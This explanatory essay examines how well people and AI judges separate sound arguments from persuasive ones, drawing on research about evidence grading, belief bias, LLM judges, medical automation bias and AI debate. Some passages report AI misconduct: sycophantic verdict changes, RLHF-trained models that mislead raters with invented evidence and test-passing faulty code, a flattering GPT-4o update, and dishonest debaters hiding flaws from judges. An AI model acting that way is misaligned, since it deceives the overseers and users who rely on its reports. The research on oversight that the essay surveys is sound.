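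The result for "high" findings is less damaging than it looks, because there were only 17. Twelve were stable on the strictest definition, so the true rate of stability could plausibly be anywhere from 44 to 90 per cent.

The researchers also calculated a *C index*, which is the chance that a randomly chosen estimate that stayed stable had a higher grade than one that didn't, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5, and GRADE scored between 0.56 and 0.58. On these figures, a grade hardly helps to predict which estimates will change.

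But the test was unfavorable to GRADE in one respect. It included only sets of trials that eventually earned a "high" rating, so it left out questions on which the evidence stayed poor or contradictory, where early estimates might have changed most. The final estimates also included the early trials, so some stability was automatic.

Djulbegovic and colleagues compared 207 Cochrane reviews with their later updates. The odds that a "low" or "very low" rating rose to the upper half of the scale were about twice the odds that a rating in the upper half fell. GRADE's designers would hope for this result, but it's a fairly weak test. Having too few patients is one reason for a low rating, and new trials add patients, so we would expect many low ratings to rise even if the first estimate was accurate.

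On average, the estimates barely changed, whether the rating had risen or fallen, and an effect changed direction in only six reviews. Changes in opposite directions could cancel out in the average, and only 16 reviews with usable estimates had ratings that fell to the lower half, so these results don't prove that low-rated estimates are as accurate as high-rated ones. But they give no sign that weak evidence systematically exaggerates how well treatments work.

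A later analysis of 150 pairs of reviews was more favourable to GRADE. In *What is the probability that higher vs lower quality of evidence represents*, Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues counted an estimate as probably true if it hardly changed when the review was updated. When they allowed a change of up to 10 per cent, the chance that an estimate held fell by about 20 per cent with each step down the scale. They also report that 53 per cent of "high" estimates held, compared with 25 per cent of all others, apparently with a stricter limit of 5 per cent.

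The advantage may belong mostly to the top level. Of 29 Cochrane findings initially rated "high", 27 (93 per cent) kept the same direction and statistical significance after an update. So did 76 per cent of "moderate" findings, 65 per cent of "low" ones and 75 per cent of "very low" ones, which makes "very low" findings about as stable as "moderate" ones. This evidence gives doctors good reason to trust a "high" rating more than the others, but not to treat the four levels as evenly spaced.

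All of these studies use stability as a substitute for truth. New trials can agree with old ones because they share a fault, for example if a manufacturer runs most of them and publishes only those that went well. Raters should lower the grade if they notice this, but they can't always see which trials are missing. The estimate could then stay the same and keep its "high" rating through several updates, and still be wrong.

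## Whether graders can separate sound arguments from persuasive ones

When the Melbourne raters chose the better-justified of two answers, they were mostly comparing their impressions. Better reasoning improves a reader's impression of an argument, but a conclusion the reader already accepts, a moving story or a confident tone can also improve it. If graders respond to these too, their marks partly measure persuasiveness.

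### Believable conclusions

In 1983 the British psychologists Jonathan Evans, Julie Barston and Paul Pollard published the classic experiments on belief bias. They gave people short arguments and told them to accept a conclusion only if it necessarily followed from the premises. Half of the arguments were valid, and half of the conclusions were believable. The table gives an example of each kind and the share of people who accepted such arguments, averaged over three experiments:

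| | Example | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | No police dogs are vicious. Some highly trained dogs are vicious. So some highly trained dogs are not police dogs. | 89% |
| Valid, unbelievable | No nutritional things are inexpensive. Some vitamin tablets are inexpensive. So some vitamin tablets are not nutritional. | 56% |
| Invalid, believable | No addictive things are inexpensive. Some cigarettes are inexpensive. So some addictive things are not cigarettes. | 71% |
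| Invalid, unbelievable | No millionaires are hard workers. Some rich people are hard workers. So some millionaires are not rich people. | 10% |

The argument about cigarettes is invalid because, if every addictive thing were an expensive cigarette, its premises would still be true but its conclusion would be false. Most people missed this, apparently because they already knew that things other than cigarettes are addictive. On average, a believable conclusion raised acceptance by 47 percentage points, and validity raised it by 32.

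We can treat these people as graders and measure how strongly their approval indicated that an argument was valid. When the conclusion was unbelievable, they were 5.6 times as likely to accept a valid argument as an invalid one, so their approval gave about 7.5 decibans of evidence for validity. When the conclusion was believable, their approval gave only about 1 deciban.

Evans and his colleagues suggested that people check an argument's logic mainly when they dislike its conclusion. In 2010 Chad Dube, Caren Rotello and Evan Heit disputed this. They asked people how confident they were in each judgement, and inferred that a believable conclusion made people readier to call both valid and invalid arguments "valid", but hardly affected how well they told the two apart. Karl Christoph Klauer and David Kellen questioned the statistics behind this inference. Dries Trippas and colleagues later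 found that beliefs affected the accuracy of more able reasoners who had enough time, but mostly changed how readily other people said "valid".

This dispute affects whether an exam board can correct for graders' beliefs. If graders are only more lenient towards conclusions they believe, a board that knows those beliefs could adjust the marks. If they stop checking the logic, no adjustment can work, because the marks contain no information about whether the argument is valid.

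In everyday life, it is sensible to look harder for a mistake when an argument has an absurd conclusion. But a grader who does this will miss more errors in arguments for accepted views, which few other people are likely to check either.

### Emotional wording and missed fallacies

Writers can also make a flaw harder to see without changing the argument's logic. Chen, Greschner and colleagues (2025), in *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred*, took 200 short fallacious arguments from educational websites and had four AI models write 800 emotional versions. The models added a personal story or a vivid image, or replaced neutral words with loaded ones. One original argument was that more and more people keep ferrets, so ferrets must make wonderful companions. A model kept this reasoning and invited readers to imagine the joy of watching ferrets dart around the room.

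Three people read each argument, chose one of five fallacies or "none", said which emotion they felt most strongly, and rated how convincing the argument was. They called 91 per cent of the original arguments fallacious and 86 per cent of the emotional ones. They were also worse at naming the fallacy in the emotional arguments. Their score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines how many fallacies of each type they found with how often their labels were right, fell by 14.5 per cent from 0.563.

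Some of this drop may have occurred because the "correct" label no longer fitted some of the new versions. In an earlier check of a sample, human judges thought that the AI models had preserved the original reasoning in 89 per cent of cases. Readers often did not feel the intended emotion, and in almost half of cases they felt none. Those who reported fear or sadness were worse at naming fallacies than those who reported enjoyment, but the researchers did not assign these feelings, so we can't tell whether fear impaired their reasoning.

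The emotional versions were only 0.04 standard deviations more convincing than the originals. Whether readers noticed a fallacy made a much bigger difference. Arguments in which they saw none scored about 0.9 standard deviations above average, far ahead of arguments with any of the five labels. This is partly reassuring because it suggests that people find an argument less convincing once they notice its flaws.

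But every original argument in the study was fallacious, so the highest ratings went mostly to arguments whose flaws readers had missed, except when they chose "none" because the fallacy they noticed wasn't on the list. Being convinced may also have led readers to miss flaws, since people may stop looking for them once they find an argument convincing, as Evans suggested. In either case, a grader's sincere belief that an argument has no fallacy is weak evidence that it has none.

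### Winning a debate by not conceding

In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026) tried to measure persuasiveness and logical quality separately. They ran 192 debates about government intervention in healthcare, immigration and welfare. The 22 debaters were 13 computer science students and three versions each of three AI models.

To measure persuasiveness, researchers showed 3,234 people pairs of short excerpts and asked which speaker was more persuasive. Seven people judged each of 1,386 pairs, giving 9,702 judgements. The researchers then ranked the debaters with the Bradley–Terry model. All nine AI versions ranked above all thirteen students.

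To measure logical quality, they used formal rules for debates devised by Henry Prakken, a philosopher and computer scientist. Each sentence counts as one of six moves, such as making a claim, asking why, giving a reason or conceding a point. A debater loses by conceding the opponent's opening claim or withdrawing their own. A second Bradley–Terry ranking, based on these wins and losses, put a student first and had five students in the top ten. The version of GPT-4o that people found most persuasive fell to thirteenth, and the student they found least persuasive rose to tenth. The two rankings put 88 of the 231 possible pairs of debaters in opposite orders.

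Robinson and colleagues conclude that sounding persuasive and arguing well are different skills. That is probably true, but their measure of logic is too weak to show it. Nobody checked whether the winners' premises supported their conclusions. Each AI debater judged for itself whether it had conceded or withdrawn its claim, so the result could depend on how readily it conceded rather than on how good its arguments were. Getting an opponent to concede is also a form of persuasion, with the opponent as the audience.

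The software that identified the moves scored only about 0.6 out of 1 when the researchers tested it on 60 sentences, ten of each kind. Many of its errors came from confusing two kinds of question, which matters less to the result than missing a concession would. But even without the questions, it scored only about 0.75. The researchers acknowledge most of these limits, but they did not test whether the difference between the rankings could be due to chance.

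The persuasiveness ranking is more trustworthy. Individual judges agreed poorly with one another, but the groups of left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning judges produced very similar rankings.

### AI judges and better advocates

A judge should respond to good arguments, but the result of a case shouldn't depend on who could afford the better lawyer. Suttle and Lillis (2026) tested whether AI models meet this standard, using 15 real appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland, in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*. The judges in each appeal had disagreed, so competent lawyers could defend either side.

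Four AI models acted as advocates and wrote arguments for both sides of each case. Twenty AI judges, some of them the same model with more or less time to reason, then decided the cases. In each trial the two sides had different advocates, assigned at random. If only the merits of a case mattered, each advocate would win about half the time. The researchers measured the departure from this as

|m₁ − m₂| / 2n,

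where m₁ and m₂ are the two advocates' wins and n is the number of trials. If one advocate wins 75 trials out of 100, the measure is 50/200, or 0.25, which means that advocate won 25 percentage points more often than half the time.

Every judge was open to persuasion. On average, the better advocate of a pair won between 58 and 70 per cent of the time, depending on the judge. This table shows five of the judges:

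| Judge | Better advocate's wins, most unequal pairing | Verdict changed when the order was reversed | Changed after an opposing argument alone | Changed when the argument replied to its own verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 18% | 11% | 55% |
| GPT-5.1 | 72% | 17% | 17% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 90% | 16% | 76% | 59% |
| Qwen3-32B | 82% | 26% | 93% | 69% |
| GPT-5-nano | 63% | 58% | 82% | 77% |

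GPT-5-nano, which used minimal reasoning, changed its verdict 58 per cent of the time when Suttle and Lillis presented the same arguments in the opposite order, about as often as if it had guessed at random. The first column of figures alone makes it seem the hardest to sway, but it resisted good advocates mainly because it couldn't tell good arguments from bad ones. A test of whether a grader resists persuasion should therefore also check that the grader responds to good arguments.

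The last two columns show what happened when a judge first decided a case with no arguments and then read an argument for the other side. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely changed its verdict if it saw the case afresh, but did so more than half the time if the argument came as a user's reply to its own verdict. The researchers attribute this to *sycophancy*, a tendency to agree with the user, which they trace to training models to be helpful. Presenting arguments from both sides largely removes the problem, since the judge then has no single user to agree with.

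It is harder to tell whether the better advocates had sounder arguments or just presented them better. The researchers had two of the advocate models each argue against a copy of itself, and gave one side a summary of the arguments from the real case. The side with the summary won more often in all eight match-ups, but usually by a small margin, taking 51 to 68 per cent of trials. Legal content therefore had some influence. The better advocates' advantage didn't shrink much when every advocate received the summaries, so presentation, or skill in choosing among the points, probably mattered too.

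Two human experts, both law graduates, compared 180 pairs of arguments and agreed on 100, only slightly more than expected by chance, so their judgments couldn't settle the question. Both experts rated GPT-5.1 the best advocate, as did the AI judges. The AI judges consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive, but neither expert ranked it last. None of the 20 AI judges is among today's strongest models, so their exact figures are less useful than the methods for testing newer models.

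### What persuades people and models

*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) tested eight AI models on replies from an online forum where people post an opinion and publicly acknowledge any reply that changes their mind. The models played the original poster and reacted to 3,016 replies that had changed the poster's mind and 3,016 from the same discussions that had not. The best model, GPT-5.5, matched the person's reaction 59 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

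The models made very different mistakes. GLM-4.7 accepted 38 per cent of the replies that had changed someone's mind and 27 per cent of those that had not, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted 84 and 75 per cent. The models still agreed with one another more than with the people, so adding more models to a panel would partly repeat the same judgement.

Longer replies and replies with links were more likely to persuade both people and models. People were also more likely to change their minds when a reply introduced new vocabulary, while the models preferred replies that stayed close to the words of the original post. Formatting such as bullet points had almost the same estimated effect on people and models, although the researchers say it influences models more. The effect was statistically significant only for the models, which supplied eight times as many judgements.

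The study shows that a model's marks are a poor substitute for asking people what persuades them, and that neither people nor models respond only to logic. It doesn't show that people judge arguments better than models do. The forum records only whether a reply changed someone's mind, so a model that ignored a persuasive but unsound reply would count as mistaken.

Models can also give too much weight to signs of authority. Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) describes tests of 20 models, which accepted medical errors more often in realistic hospital discharge notes than in social media conversations. A grader checking medical notes for errors shouldn't start by assuming they are reliable, even though it is reasonable to trust a doctor's notes more than a stranger's post.

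### Doctors checking AI-written advice

Experts may miss false premises even when they have the training to check them. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) describes a study in which junior clinicians looked for false statements in medical information produced by GPT-4o. The clinicians found 15.8 per cent of the false statements, and 13 per cent of the clinicians found none. They did no better when the consequences for the patient were more serious. The encounters were simulated, and experienced doctors might catch more, but these clinicians had the kind of medical training that a marking scheme would rely on.

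A randomised trial tested how faulty advice affects doctors' diagnostic reasoning. According to its preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, the doctors were from medical institutions in Pakistan and took part in the summer of 2025. NEJM Clinician reports that 44 doctors diagnosed six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. One group's advice was free of errors, while the researchers had inserted clinically significant mistakes into the other's. The group with faulty advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. Ashoo gives the accuracy of its first-choice diagnoses as 76 per cent, compared with 90 per cent for the other group, but this was not the trial's main measure.

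All the doctors had completed a 20-hour course on using AI. The trial had no untrained group, so it shows only that trained doctors can still be misled, not that such training makes no difference, as Ashoo concludes. It also measured the doctors' diagnoses rather than how well they could grade the AI's reasoning. They might have found more mistakes if they had been asked to look for them.

Explanations can make this worse. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, gave 111 medical students correct explanations, misleading ones or none. The misleading explanations made their diagnoses less accurate, while the correct ones did not significantly improve accuracy. After students read misleading explanations, their confidence did not reliably indicate which of their answers were right, so a supervisor couldn't have found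 the errors by asking how sure they were.

The order of reading matters too. According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, doctors and lay people deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation before making their own judgement. Doctors deferred most when an explanation came first. An examiner could easily reduce this effect by writing down an answer before reading the script.

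It is often easy to check whether a cited study exists, but much harder to check whether someone has combined several studies correctly. Ashoo points out that each citation and statement can be defensible on its own while the final recommendation is wrong. To find the error, a doctor may have to read the studies and rebuild the argument. He says there is little direct evidence of how well doctors do this when all the citations are accurate.

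### When models learn from approval

*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) reports that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to charity. Their arguments may still have been sound, since good arguments can raise money too. But an earlier study by Hackenburg's group, with nearly 77,000 participants, found that training and instructions that made AI models more persuasive about politics also tended to make their factual claims less accurate.

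Developers can make models more convincing without intending to. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people rate a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce answers like those they approve of. Suppose that raters approve 80 per cent of correct answers, 80 per cent of convincing wrong answers and 10 per cent of obviously wrong ones:

| | Correct | Convincing but wrong | Obviously wrong | Approved |
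|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 10% | 40% | 52% |
| After training | 50% | 50% | 0% | 80% |

Approval has risen from 52 to 80 per cent, but the model answers no more questions correctly than before. If convincing errors are easier to learn than correct answers, training can easily produce this result.

In 2024 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested whether people can tell correct answers from merely convincing ones in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained models on questions about long texts and on programming problems, then gave people three to ten minutes to check the answers. Training made people more likely to approve of the answers but did not make the answers more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the questions about texts and by 18 for the programs. The trained models learned to select or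 invent supporting evidence, and to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests people were likely to run.

Those models were small by today's standards, and people with more time would have caught more errors. But a similar problem soon appeared in a commercial product. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company said a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed.

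A grader that is good enough to rank existing arguments may stop working once developers train a model on its marks, because the training rewards any argument that the grader marks too highly. Developers can avoid this where a program can check the answers, but for arguments about law or medical treatment they often have only the judgements of people or other models.

### Judging an argument by its critics

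Another approach is to have a critic look for flaws, rather than leave the grader to find them alone, and to judge the argument by how well it holds up. Courts and scientific journals have long worked this way. In 1995 the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung gave the idea a simple mathematical form. He ignored the content of arguments and recorded only which arguments attack which others.

Consider the dinner at which people who ate oysters fell ill:

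- A: The oysters made the guests ill.
- B: The guests who ate oysters also shared a jug of well water, so the water may have made them ill. (This attacks A.)
- C: A laboratory tested the well and found it clean. (This attacks B.)

In the most cautious version of Dung's method, we accept every argument that nobody has attacked, reject whatever the accepted arguments attack, and repeat. Nobody has attacked C, so we accept it and reject B. With B rejected, no remaining argument attacks A, so we accept A too. If someone adds that the laboratory tested the wrong well, we reject C, accept B and reject A.

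This method explains how a defeasible argument can lose and regain its standing as a discussion goes on. But somebody still has to decide which attacks succeed, and the result depends on which attacks people have thought of. John Perry attacked Kelvin's estimate three decades after Kelvin made it, and most specialists judged that the attack had failed.

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed using debates between AI systems to help people judge arguments they couldn't check alone. Two copies of a model defend different answers, and a person judges which made the better case. The proposal relies on the hope that it is harder to defend a lie than to expose one. If one debater makes a long argument, the other can single out a step as wrong. The first debater then has to break that step into smaller ones, and the process repeats. If each round divides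 a step into ten, six rounds reduce an argument of a million steps to a single step, which the judge can check.

Akbir Khan and colleagues tested a simpler version in 2024. Two AI models debated the answer to a question about a story the judge hadn't read, and they could show the judge verified quotations from it. Human judges chose the right answer 60 per cent of the time without a debate and 88 per cent with one. AI judges improved from 48 to 76 per cent. Judges were also more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, the opposite of what Wen and colleagues found when they trained single models.

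Much of that success came from the quotations, which judges could trust. Later that year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that debates helped AI judges when only the debaters had read the text. On other tasks, such as mathematics, debates gave mixed results compared with letting the judge answer directly.

In 2025 Salman Rahman and colleagues tried debate on a harder problem, disputed claims about Covid-19 on which the judges already had opinions. People who read a debate between two AI advisers judged the claims about 10 per cent more accurately than people who heard from one adviser. The gain was about 15 per cent for people with mainstream views and about 5 per cent for sceptics, whose prior beliefs were more often wrong. Debate therefore reduces the effect of prior beliefs but doesn't remove it.

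The 2026 trials by Suttle and Lillis give reason for caution about using debate in law. The judges read arguments from both sides, but the advocates could not reply to each other. Even the most consistent judge, a version of Gemini 3.1 Pro, reversed its verdict in 11 per cent of trials when the order of the arguments was switched. The advocates also had no equivalent of a verified quotation that could settle a hard case.

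### Flaws that neither side can find

A critic can only point out flaws it can find. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described debates between people in which a dishonest debater won by giving a long argument with a mistake somewhere in it. The honest debater could see that the conclusion was wrong but couldn't say which step had failed. Barnes and Christiano called this the problem of *obfuscated arguments*.

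Suppose a dishonest debater makes an argument with 100 steps, each of which looks 99 per cent certain, and exactly one is false. If the honest debater challenges a step at random, there is a 99 per cent chance that it is true, and the dishonest debater will seem to have answered the criticism. The honest debater can object that the steps are too uncertain to support the conclusion. Hartry Field's rule supports this objection, because with 100 premises at 0.99, the minimum reasonable confidence in the conclusion is 100 × 0.99 − 99, which is zero. But the same objection applies to an honest argument of 100 steps, and a judge who rejected every long argument would reject many good ones.

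Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a solution in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One debater, the *prover*, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the *estimator*, gives each smaller claim a probability, without having to find the false one. The prover must then pick a probability it thinks is too high or too low and dispute it. In a 100-step argument, an estimator that suspects a hidden flaw can spread its doubt over all the steps. If the prover can't show that any of these estimates is wrong, it can't rely on the combined certainty of the steps.

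The researchers proved that under certain assumptions an honest debater can win without much more computing power than its opponent. One assumption is that the conclusion is *stable*, meaning that small errors in the estimates for the steps don't change it much. Arguments that rely on several independent pieces of evidence may meet this condition, since each piece can be slightly weaker than it looks without much affecting the conclusion. A long chain in which every step is essential is much less likely to meet it, because small doubts about the steps add up. In mathematics, a proof checker can remove those doubts by checking every step, but in an argument about a patient or a statute, the judge has to decide whether an estimate such as 0.99 is right for each step.
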